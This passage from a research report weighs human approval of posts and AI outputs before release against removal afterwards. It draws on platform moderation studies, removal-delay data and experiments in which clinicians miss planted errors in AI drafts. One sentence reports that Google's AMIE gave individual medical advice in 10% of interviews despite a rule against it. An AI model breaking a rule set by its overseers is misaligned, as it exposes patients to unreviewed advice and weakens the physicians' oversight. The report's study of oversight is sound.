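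To find similar groups, the researchers trained a model to estimate how likely each group was to turn approvals on, based on its size, activity, reports, deletions and other features. They then used propensity score matching to pair each adopting group with a non-adopting group that had nearly the same estimated likelihood. They followed each pair for 28 days before and after the adopting group made the change.

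After the change, the share of posts that members reported fell from about 0.75% to 0.10% in the adopting groups and from 0.78% to 0.60% in the matched groups. If the rate in the adopting groups had fallen by the same proportion as in the matched groups, it would have been about 0.58%, so approval seems to have cut it by more than 80%. Reports are a better measure than the count of visible bad edits on Wikipedia, because they come from members who saw the posts and not from the reviewers who let them through. However, members may be slower to report a post they know a leader has accepted.

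Posts fell too, from about 80 a day to about 30. Total comments fell from 402 a day to 233, but comments per post rose from 7.6 to 13.4. A harmful post that a leader approves by mistake could therefore reach more people than it would have in a busier feed.

Leaders rejected far more posts than members would have reported. By the end of the study, members submitted about 58 posts a day and the groups published about 30. At the matched groups' report rate, 58 unfiltered posts a day would produce about one report every three days. Averages therefore imply, roughly, that leaders withheld nearly 90 posts for each reported post they avoided. Not all of those 90 were false alarms, because leaders also reject adverts, repeated questions and off-topic posts, which members might have ignored. But the estimate suggests that most of the work, and most of the lost posts, had little to do with serious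 harm.

### Filtering and deterrence

Approval reduced the number of posts because leaders rejected some and members stopped submitting others. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could separate the two effects because Facebook recorded submissions as well as published posts. Members submitted 76 posts a day just after the change and 58 four weeks later. If the groups would otherwise have stayed at about 80 posts a day, then by the end members were withholding about 22 a day and leaders were rejecting about 28.

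The average group approved about 63% of submissions, and that share stayed steady throughout the month. If deterrence had mainly reduced bad posts, the remaining submissions should have been better and leaders should have approved a larger share of them. The steady share suggests that members held back good and bad posts alike, unless leaders also became stricter. The number of submissions was lower at the end of the month than at the start, so deterrence may have grown after the study ended.

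Waiting for approval probably contributed to the loss of posts. The typical group took an average of 2.7 hours to accept a post, and a quarter of groups took more than 5.75 hours. Groups that responded more slowly lost more posts, as did larger groups and those that rejected more.

Rejection doesn't discourage an AI model, so only the filtering part of the Facebook result could carry over to AI outputs. Filtering may not require rejecting many posts, since reports fell by about as much in the groups that approved more than 84% of posts as in the average group. Leaders in those groups seem to have found most of the posts that would have drawn reports while approving nearly everything else.

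Leaders also went from spending about 25% of their time in the group using moderation tools to about 45%. By the fourth week, the average leader spent no more time in the group than before, but the groups had appointed more leaders. Time per leader rose in large groups and fell in small ones.

### Would the trouble have passed anyway?

Groups tended to turn approvals on when they were having problems. Comments had been rising for weeks, and reports and deletions jumped on the day of the change or the day before. In a summary for Meta, Facebook's owner, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that leaders may have been reacting to "a significant negative event". When two groups had looked alike four weeks earlier and only one adopted approvals, a model using moderation records could identify the adopter 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

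Approval could look more effective than it is if leaders turn it on when trouble flares up. Suppose two members of a gardening group start a furious argument, others report dozens of posts, and the leader turns on approvals that evening. The argument might have ended by the weekend anyway. If so, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of approvals.

To deal with this, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched groups that adopted approvals with groups that didn't, using their records from five days over the previous four weeks and their reports, deletions and activity on the day of the change, up to the hour it happened. The comparison groups had therefore been through similar trouble. The report rate fell by 87% in the groups that adopted approvals and by about 23% in the comparison groups, which gives a rough idea of how much it would have fallen without approvals.

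Matching can only balance what Facebook recorded. Two groups may have the same number of reports on the same day but differ in ways that lead only one leader to turn on approvals. A leader who expects the trouble to get worse is more likely to turn them on, which would make the study underestimate the benefit. That leader may also warn members privately or recruit a stricter moderator, and the study's estimate would then include the effect of those steps. The researchers also dropped 1,426 adopting groups, 16% of the total, because they could find no good match. The results may not apply to those groups, which could include some with the worst trouble.

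A hidden difference of this kind could easily explain part of the fall in reports. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because similar problems would have had to decline almost four times as much in one set of groups as in the other. Leaders certainly did filter posts, since Facebook's records contain the ones they refused.

### Fewer recipes, but more successful Reddit posts

Deterrence can be much weaker than it was on Facebook. In *Pre-Moderation in Online Brand Communities*, Pethig (2025) studied a large recipe-sharing site for owners of a kitchen appliance. When the company behind the site began checking recipes before publication, the number published fell by 4.4%. Inexperienced users published fewer recipes in categories that were already crowded, and the likely delay seems to have deterred some experienced users. Likes hardly changed. A working-paper version also reports that the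 published recipes were less novel.

The company was protecting its brand as well as quality, so the study does not show whether approval stopped any harmful recipes. Delay also matters less here than in the Facebook study, because a recipe will be just as useful next week, while a question to a Facebook group may be pointless by the time a leader approves it.

A check before publication doesn't have to reduce good contributions. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested software that checks a post while its author is still writing it. Volunteer moderators in 33 Reddit communities wrote the rules. In a community that accepts only questions, for example, the software could block a title without a question mark and display the reason. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 users to write with or without this help.

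Users who had the help submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours, so the posts never submitted were mostly ones that would not have stayed up. Reports fell by 9.4%, and automatic removals by 34.9%. This was not review before release, because no person approved the posts, and simple text rules cannot catch a cruel joke or a false rumour. But users found out at once what was wrong and could fix it, whereas a Facebook member may wait for hours and a Wikipedia editor may never hear back. Delay and lack of feedback may explain some of the deterrence that people attribute to approval itself.

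### Randomised tests of earlier checks

The neighbourhood social network Nextdoor randomly assigned users to different feeds in two trials, one with late filtering and one with early filtering. Software did the filtering in both. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) analysed 100,000 users from each trial in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Users with the filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments than users without it. Much of the audience had already read the comments before anyone reported them, and 2% of the hidden comments stayed up for more than a week. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts almost as soon as people wrote them and hid the worst from the feed. Views of offensive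 posts fell by 95%.

The gap between 12% and 95% doesn't cleanly measure the value of acting early, because the trials covered different kinds of content and used different models. In the second trial, the researchers also used the software's own scores to decide which posts were offensive. The 95% therefore shows that the filter hid what it had flagged, not that it found 95% of what users would consider offensive. The Wikipedia evidence has the same problem, and a human reviewer's results would need the same caution if that reviewer also decided what counted as harmful.

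Neither trial found any significant change in how often people visited, what they read or what they posted, which seems to fit the Wikipedia finding that hiding bad contributions does not improve later ones. But Nextdoor randomised readers rather than authors. A rude post was hidden from some readers and visible to others, whichever group its author was in, so the trials cannot show how people behave when their own posts are hidden from everyone. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier study of Facebook comments in which authors became less likely to repeat an offence if the platform removed the comment and told them. Hiding the comment without telling them had no such effect.

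*Does preventive content moderation improve online discourse?*, by Bronner, Tomás-Valiente and colleagues, describes an experiment at the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* that comes closer to testing human approval. Staff randomly divide articles into two groups. In one group, an algorithm publishes or deletes most comments and sends the uncertain ones to human moderators before anyone else can read them. In the other, nobody systematically screens comments before they appear. The researchers expect screening to reduce harmful comments but also to slow discussion and cost more.

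They have published the design but no results. The experiment will measure the combined effect of the algorithm and the moderators. A company with too many AI outputs to read would probably combine the two in a similar way. The two sets of articles may also affect each other. A reader whose abusive comment disappears under one article can post it under another, and if that article has no screening, the difference between the two groups will exaggerate how much abuse screening prevents.

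## Measurements of removal after publication

Researchers can track the likes, shares and comments on a public post and record when it disappears. They can then estimate the share of engagement that removal prevented, which takes far more work than counting removals. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for online safety workers, describes removal counts as the most basic metrics, cheap and easy to produce.

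### Predicting the audience a removed post lost

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimated the prevented share for public Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They measured how quickly posts gather engagement (likes, shares, comments and similar reactions) and built a model from this to predict a post's future engagement.

Northeastern University researchers followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023, according to the university's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*. They checked the English pages every six hours and the others every two hours.

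| Language | Posts removed | Share of posts removed | Share of engagement going to the top 1% of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12,864 | 0.7% | 58% |
| Ukrainian | 1,071 | 0.2% | 45% |
| Russian | 2,223 | 0.5% | 57% |

Removing posts from Facebook prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement that a model predicted they would get. Facebook removed posts slowly compared with how fast its news feed spread them. The median post got half of its engagement within three hours, and 83.5% of engagement came within two days, so a post removed the next morning had typically already received most of its engagement.

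Edelson told the university that most of the removed posts were "a variety of spam", such as clickbait and fraud, but the researchers did not establish why each post disappeared. The result is therefore weak evidence about threats or intimate pictures, which may spread differently and which Facebook may treat as more urgent.

The prevented share also covers only the posts that somebody removed. It estimates 1 − *F*(*T*) in the exposure formula, and the share of harmful posts that staff ever remove, *d*, has to come from elsewhere. In *From moderation to chaos*, Cazzamatta (2026) examined 2,053 articles in which Meta's fact-checking partners in eight European and Latin American countries had debunked a false claim, and found that the platforms had deleted the false content in about 30% of cases. If staff remove 30% of harmful posts and each removal prevents 27% of a post's engagement, they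 prevent about 8% of the total engagement with harmful posts. The figure for spam or nudity could be much higher, because platforms often label false claims instead of deleting them.

Edelson and colleagues suggest that their measure could help platforms decide what to review first. If Facebook could predict which 1% of English posts would become most popular, reviewers who checked only those posts would cover 58% of all engagement, though no forecast is that accurate.

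### The weeks around the Capitol riot

Edelson also worked on the earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, which covers about 2 million posts by 2,551 US news pages. The posts date from the weeks before and after a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 10,811 of them later disappeared.

The researchers predicted the engagement a removed post would have received using the average for surviving posts on the same page. If a page's posts typically gain another 40 reactions after their 21st hour, a post removed at that point with 160 reactions has an expected total of 200, so its removal prevented 20% of the expected reactions. The researchers tested the method by pretending to delete 10,000 posts that had stayed up. Their predictions of total engagement were within 3.2% for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones. These errors are small, but Facebook had no reason to remove those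 posts, and spam may gain and lose popularity differently.

In the three weeks before the crisis, removed posts had been up for a median of at least 21 hours, and removal prevented 21% of their expected engagement. The 21% figure is often quoted but covers only 3,843 of the 10,811 posts. From 4 to 11 January the prevented share was about 26%. It dropped to 15% after Facebook announced stricter rules in response to the riot and began to take down older posts, many of which almost nobody was still reading. A typical post had received 90% of its engagement within 30 hours, and removing posts that had been up for longer than that prevented just 0.6%.

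Goldstein and colleagues counted a post as viral if it reached about 14,600 engagements. Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed before the crisis had gone viral, but those 61 had received 45% of all the engagement. They also stayed up slightly longer than the rest. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post collected 1,583 engagements, while an ordinary one collected 7.5. Removing a viral post an hour earlier therefore prevents about 200 times as much engagement as removing an ordinary post an hour earlier.

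The method can overstate or understate the prevented share. The researchers checked each post only once a day, so a post could have stayed up for almost 24 hours after they last recorded it, which would make the share too high. But the data may lack posts that appeared and vanished between two checks, and those quick removals prevent the most engagement. Posts that Facebook blocked before publication are missing too. The study therefore measures the slower part of Facebook's moderation. The 2023 data have shorter gaps between checks and a slightly higher prevented share, although they could still lack posts removed within their first few hours.

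### How long illegal posts stay online

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, created a public database of moderation decisions. Truong and colleagues used it to calculate the expected delay between posting and removal for posts that platforms removed as illegal in 2024, fitting a curve to each platform's records.

| Platform | Removals examined | Expected delay |
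|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

If a post has the same chance of removal each day, as in the curve, TikTok removes about 15% of these posts in their first day and Facebook about 3%. The records contain more very long delays than the curve predicts, so the true average delays are probably longer.

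YouTube's expected delay in this table is long mainly because 92% of its removals were for copyright violations, which had an expected delay of 276 days. A film studio may find a copied clip years after somebody uploaded it, and the clip will have harmed few of its viewers. The two platforms that reported detailed categories had similar delays for hate speech (12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok) but very different delays for content that endangers children (88 days on YouTube and one day on TikTok). TikTok's expected delay was six days for intimate images shared without consent and 54 days for fraud.

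These records are also a small and unusual selection. Platforms don't have to decide whether a post is illegal if it breaks their own rules, and they classified more than 99% of moderated content as rule-breaking only. Truong and colleagues left those decisions out. If platforms deal with the obvious cases quickly under their own rules, the delays in the table overstate how long a typical harmful post stays up. The researchers also had to exclude X, formerly Twitter, because its data looked suspicious.

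Most of the delay in removing a post seems to come before anyone reports it to the platform. Most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it, so faster detection would help much more than faster decisions. An organisation that publishes its own AI outputs can detect problems more easily, because its staff know where every new item is and can check them without waiting for a complaint.

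### What a one-day delay costs

Truong and colleagues' simulation uses a network of 1.8 million follower connections from Twitter data. At each step, a simulated user may write a new post, share one from their feed or do nothing, and users prefer to share posts that are appealing, recent and popular. Each illegal post has a fixed chance of removal at each step, and removal deletes it from every feed. For each set of conditions, the researchers ran the simulation 70 times with removal and 70 times without.

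The study compared three outcomes. *Prevalence* is the average share of users' feeds made up of illegal posts, *impressions* is the number of times users see such posts, and *reach* is the number of different users who see at least one. When the expected delay was under nine hours, removal cut all three by 95% to 100%. With longer delays, the reduction in prevalence shrank steadily and was negligible at 46 days. Reach and impressions were more sensitive to short delays, and a one-day delay left only the 60% reduction reported earlier. According to these results, removal still reduces prevalence somewhat on TikTok and Facebook, but not significantly on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

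Schneider and Rizoiu modelled removal after a day too, and the Facebook posts in the baseline period had been up for about as long. The estimates differ widely:

| Study | What was removed | Delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Simulated illegal posts | One day on average | About 60% of views |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Modelled #climatescam tweets | 24 hours | 29% of harmful posts |
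| Goldstein and colleagues | Real Facebook posts | Median of at least 21 hours | 21% of engagement |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Modelled #americafirst tweets | 24 hours | 13% of harmful posts |

The 60% reduction is probably too high for a platform where posts spread quickly. Truong and colleagues set their users' activity from daily averages, so each step of the simulation appears to represent one day. An illegal post with an expected delay of nine hours then has a 93% chance of removal at the first step, and one with an expected delay of a day has a 63% chance. These figures are very close to the simulated reductions, which suggests that the simulation leaves out most of the spread within the first day. On Facebook, a typical post gets half of its engagement within three hours. If the remainder kept halving every three hours, random removals with an average delay of nine hours would prevent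 about a third of the engagement, compared with 95% in the simulation.

Schneider and Rizoiu's result is surprising for the opposite reason. In their model, removal after 24 hours can still prevent some posts, even though discussions under #climatescam had a median half-life of about seven and a half minutes, which makes 24 hours more than 190 half-lives. A post's influence fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly, rather than halving at regular intervals. Under #climatescam, about 14% of the posts that a tweet directly inspires come after the first day.

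The effect then grows along the chain. If each harmful post leads directly to *n* others, one post produces a total of 1 / (1 − *n*), including itself. Removal lowers *n* to a smaller number *m*, so the share of harmful posts it prevents is

1 − (1 − *n*) / (1 − *m*).

For #climatescam, removal after 24 hours lowers the number of direct responses per post from 0.75 to about 0.65. Because those responses draw further responses, this 14% cut compounds into the 29% reduction in the table. This compounding is also why Schneider and Rizoiu find that moderators have more time to act when a topic is more contagious. To cut harmful posts by 20%, they would have to act within 2.2 hours under #americafirst but could wait more than a day under #climatescam. Despite the larger percentage reduction, more harmful posts remain under #climatescam, with a total of 2.8 for each original post after removal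 at 24 hours, compared with about 1.5 under #americafirst.

Removal should work better on platforms where posts draw engagement for longer. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 20 hours for Instagram and 24 hours for LinkedIn. By their equations, if a topic as contagious as #americafirst spread at Instagram's speed, removing posts after a day would give a reduction of about 28%, twice the figure for Twitter. However, they fitted the model only to tweets, and it may overestimate late engagement on other platforms. With Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes, the equations imply that 35% of direct responses come after 30 hours, whereas Goldstein and colleagues found that only 10% of engagement did.

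The studies also count different things. Schneider and Rizoiu count harmful posts, including the first one, which removal cannot prevent. Goldstein and colleagues count reactions to posts that Facebook actually removed, and their estimate needs the fewest assumptions about how content spreads. The best available estimate of the prevented share from ordinary removal is 20% to 30% for a post on a large, fast platform. The share is probably higher on slower platforms, but nobody has measured it directly.

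Some harm happens before even the shortest of these delays is over. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Government regulation can effectively curb social media dangers* (2023), Rizoiu recalls a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that made the US stock market dip within minutes. A removal team could have prevented the dip only by removing the picture almost at once.

### Deadlines in law

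Some governments have tried to speed up removal by setting deadlines. Germany and Austria used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days. France passed a similar law in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck it down, partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge to decide whether a post was illegal.

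The Digital Services Act has replaced such deadlines with a looser duty. As Truong and colleagues point out, it requires platforms to handle notices "in a timely manner" and remove illegal content "expeditiously". It sets no limit in hours, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the current EU limit.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown, including one made with AI. They must also remove any known identical copies within that time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this rule since 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the rule covers websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, as well as some others. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

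The 48-hour limit runs from the removal request, not from when the image appears. If a victim reports a picture as soon as it is posted and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the picture will have had over 80% of its engagement by then, assuming it spreads like the Facebook posts that Edelson and colleagues followed. Most victims will not find the picture that quickly. Removal may still be worth more to them than the share of engagement it prevents suggests, because an employer or a new partner could find the picture years later if it stays online.

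No official figures on compliance with the 48-hour rule seem to be available yet. In May 2026 the FTC warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because the companies appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. In September the FTC used *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to ask the public to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

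An experiment from before the deadline applied gives some idea of how legal pressure affects removal. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere uploaded 50 AI-generated nude pictures of fictional people to X. They reported half as copyright violations, which US law already gave X a strong reason to act on, and half through X's own form for non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the other 25 in three weeks.

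The pictures were of the same kind, so the reporting route almost certainly explains the difference. The test covered one platform and few pictures, and it doesn't establish whether X now meets the 48-hour deadline. But it does show that a platform may not remove a reported image even when its published policy prohibits it. An organisation that plans to rely on removal would need to test whether its reporting system works.

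Victims also have to do much of the work of getting images removed. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people whose intimate images others had shared or threatened to share. They found that platforms responded inconsistently and often took no meaningful action on reports. Thirteen interviews can't establish how often reporting fails, but they suggest why the time from posting to removal can be so much longer than the time from notice to removal. A victim has to find each copy, collect evidence and report it, then start again when the picture reappears.

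Tight deadlines can encourage wrongful removals, so Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms immediately remove only obvious cases and make other suspect posts less visible while somebody examines them. Goldstein and colleagues similarly call for research into slowing the spread of posts. Slowing the spread would provide some of the benefit of human review before release without holding up every post.

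### What removal still achieves

Removing a post can stop people from sharing it again. Five links and one post among the most widely viewed content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2022 turned out to break its rules on inauthentic behaviour. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) explains that users can no longer share anything from the websites behind those links, and that the page responsible for the post is gone. The material had reached a huge audience before removal, but the same sources could no longer use those websites or that page to spread new material on Facebook.

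The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) reminds companies that they must remove duplicates as well as the reported image. According to The Record, the agency's letters also told companies that sharing information with other platforms can limit how far such images spread. Without such sharing, a victim whose picture appears on ten sites has to make ten requests.

Removing a post also identifies the account behind it. All the posts that Facebook removed in January 2021 more than 30 hours after publication came from pages that had lost posts before. Deleting those posts prevented almost nothing, but closing a page prevents all its future posts. Facebook closed 12 of the pages in that study and removed 3,463 of their posts.

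The evidence on such bans is mixed. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts on 8 January 2021. According to *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, this reduced activity among the targeted vaccine-sceptical accounts, but posts from these and politically similar accounts became more viral and less reliable. The study compared them with earlier trends and with pro-vaccine accounts, but the weeks after the Capitol riot were an unusual time on Twitter. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that a mass ban of Reddit communities was moderately effective.

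Finally, removed posts supply examples for filters. Platforms keep lists of known harmful material and compare new uploads with them, so one person's decision about a picture can block later copies before anyone sees them. Goldstein and colleagues note that this matching works only for types of violation the platform has already defined, such as child abuse images or spam. It is also less useful against an image generator, which can produce a new picture for every request.

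## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

Reviewers can hold back a harmful output only if they notice the harm. The calculation for item-by-item approval used an assumed detection rate of 60% of harmful items. Real review queues don't fully record what reviewers miss, so experimenters measure the detection rate by planting errors in AI drafts and counting the ones reviewers catch.

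### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through a website called a patient portal. The clinician can send the AI's draft, edit it or ignore it. Clinicians approve each private reply individually before it is sent, and removing a reply afterward cannot undo its effects.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third did not address signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 physicians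 let it through. At least 13 missed each of the other errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one corrected all four.

The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and caught about a third, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. If reviewers in the earlier example of a million AI pictures did no better, approval would prevent about 33,000 of the 100,000 harmful views instead of 60,000. Removal could then prevent as many harmful views as approval if it happened within about an hour and 40 minutes, instead of 33 minutes, assuming the pictures spread as fast as tweets.

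One third is a rough estimate. If the 80 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, but they came from 20 people and only four errors. Other errors might be much easier or harder to spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians noticed 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them. In another study, 12 radiologists noticed an average of 61.8% of missing words, with scores ranging from 42% to 92%. That task was easier because the surrounding text could reveal that a word was missing.

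The simulated setting could have affected the result in either direction. The physicians may have been less careful because no patient would receive the replies, but people often try harder when they know researchers will check their work. Errors were common, appearing in more than one draft in five, but Biro and colleagues still suspect that the many error-free drafts caused a "vigilance decrement", a gradual loss of alertness. This loss could be greater where errors are rarer.

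The physicians did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Ninety per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use. An organisation therefore can't find out what share of errors its reviewers catch by asking them.

### Edited replies and unused drafts

In an earlier study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists assessed the drafts, and about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unchecked, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). When the oncologists edited a draft instead of writing from scratch, their replies were longer and more like one another's. The drafts were also long, so they probably influenced what the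 oncologists wrote, even though the oncologists were free to change everything.

Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used health records system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.39, and the clinicians thought the Gemini drafts would need less editing. Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but they also give reviewers less reason to stay alert.

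In real clinics, staff ignore most drafts. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians used 12% to 36% of drafts in the live pilots that reported a figure. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, far below the share that physicians in Biro and colleagues' study sent unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

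Clinicians may prevent more harm by ignoring AI drafts than by correcting them. Suppose that 7% of drafts are dangerous, and that clinicians use a random 20% of drafts and correct a third of the dangerous ones they use. They would then send about nine dangerous replies per 1,000 drafts, compared with 70 if the system sent every draft automatically. Most of that reduction comes from unused drafts. But the pilots counted how many drafts clinicians used, not how many errors they sent, and clinicians may have rejected drafts for their tone or length rather than their mistakes.

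Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts need. They used 144,000 of 146,000 conversations from a rural hospital system to train models and tested drafts on about 700 messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best drafts would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves, but the researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes.

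A reply written by one clinician would have saved another only 24% of the editing. Much of the editing therefore reflects personal preference. Because a heavily edited draft may not have contained errors, the amount of editing is a poor measure of how often reviewers catch them.

Some of the most important edits add something that the draft left out. Clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms 36% of the time, compared with 2% for replies from models without special instructions or training. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, which the physician replaced with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who looked only for false statements could have approved the AI's version.

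### Physicians who sign off an AI's advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, the company's experimental medical chatbot, so that a physician must approve any diagnosis before the patient sees it. AMIE interviews the patient by text but must not diagnose or recommend treatment. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, makes any changes, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

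Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the patient was interviewed once by the AI, once by a physician early in their career, and once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All the interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview, and another 19 physicians judged the results.

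The AI's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Reviewers approved the AI's message in 93.3% of cases, sometimes after editing it. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 AI cases and made it worse in 13. When a clinician had written the draft, edits improved the diagnosis in 17% to 20% of cases, probably because those drafts had more to correct. The AI's first choice was wrong in 11 cases, but reviewers withheld only four messages, so at least seven of those cases led to a message. The right diagnosis was sometimes lower on the AI's list, though, and reviewers may have corrected other cases. The independent judges rated the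 reviewer's decision as appropriate in only half of the AI cases, and their usual complaint was poor editing of the notes.

The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the AI wrote good drafts than that physicians made them safer. The clinicians were also working under unfamiliar restrictions, so the comparison probably underestimates them. Despite the rule against giving advice, the AI gave some individual medical advice in 10% of its interviews, before any physician had seen the case.

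### Fact-checkers, moderators and newsroom editors

Studies outside medicine often report accuracy, the share of all items that people judge correctly, which can be high even when the detection rate is low. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants checked 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini, using the web if they wished, and judged 75.1% correctly. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the same sentences correctly, but people did better on those where it was least confident.

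In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions, with the key facts highlighted. They accepted 84.5% of the right answers and rejected 54.8% of the wrong ones. They caught a larger share of errors than the reviewers in Biro and colleagues' study, but they also wrongly rejected 15.5% of the right answers. At these rates, reviewers in the million-picture example would stop 548 harmful pictures and hold back about 155,000 harmless ones.

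Content moderation can be harder still. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 Prolific participants judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Each participant also saw the verdict of one demographic group of earlier reviewers. Participants with no other help were 49.8% accurate, about the same as chance. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority verdict of a larger, more varied group, so some "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements.

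Newsroom research suggests that a second reviewer can catch mistakes that a first one missed. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), student and professional journalists used AI to draft scripts for short news videos, then edited them. An editor then found 15 problems serious enough to require reshooting the whole video, and traced 11 of them to the AI. Some errors still reach publication. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), reviewers found invented claims in 41% of published articles that software had labelled as AI-generated, and in 5% of those it had labelled as human-written.

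### When reviewers disagree about harm

A detection rate means little if reviewers can't agree on what they should detect. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (2023), 12 physicians judged whether AI answers to 66 medical questions could harm a patient. Their Fleiss kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.09. It is

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

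where *P*ₒ is the agreement that researchers observe and *P*ₑ is the agreement they would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The majority did not consider any answer harmful, but individual physicians objected to different ones.

Kappa tends to be low when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag five answers out of 100 and only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92 answers, because both accept 91 and both flag one. By chance alone they would agree on about 90.5, so kappa is only 0.16. This low value still reflects a real problem, because if only one of them reviews each answer, whether the company holds an answer depends largely on which reviewer gets it.

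Planted errors partly avoid disagreement about what counts as an error, because a misspelled medicine name is clearly wrong. This makes them better for testing whether reviewers notice clear mistakes than for testing whether reviewers would make the right decision about an insulting joke.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Missed errors alone don't prove it. Biro and colleagues had no group of physicians who answered without drafts, so some who overlooked the child's ketoacidosis might also have overlooked it without one.

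*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

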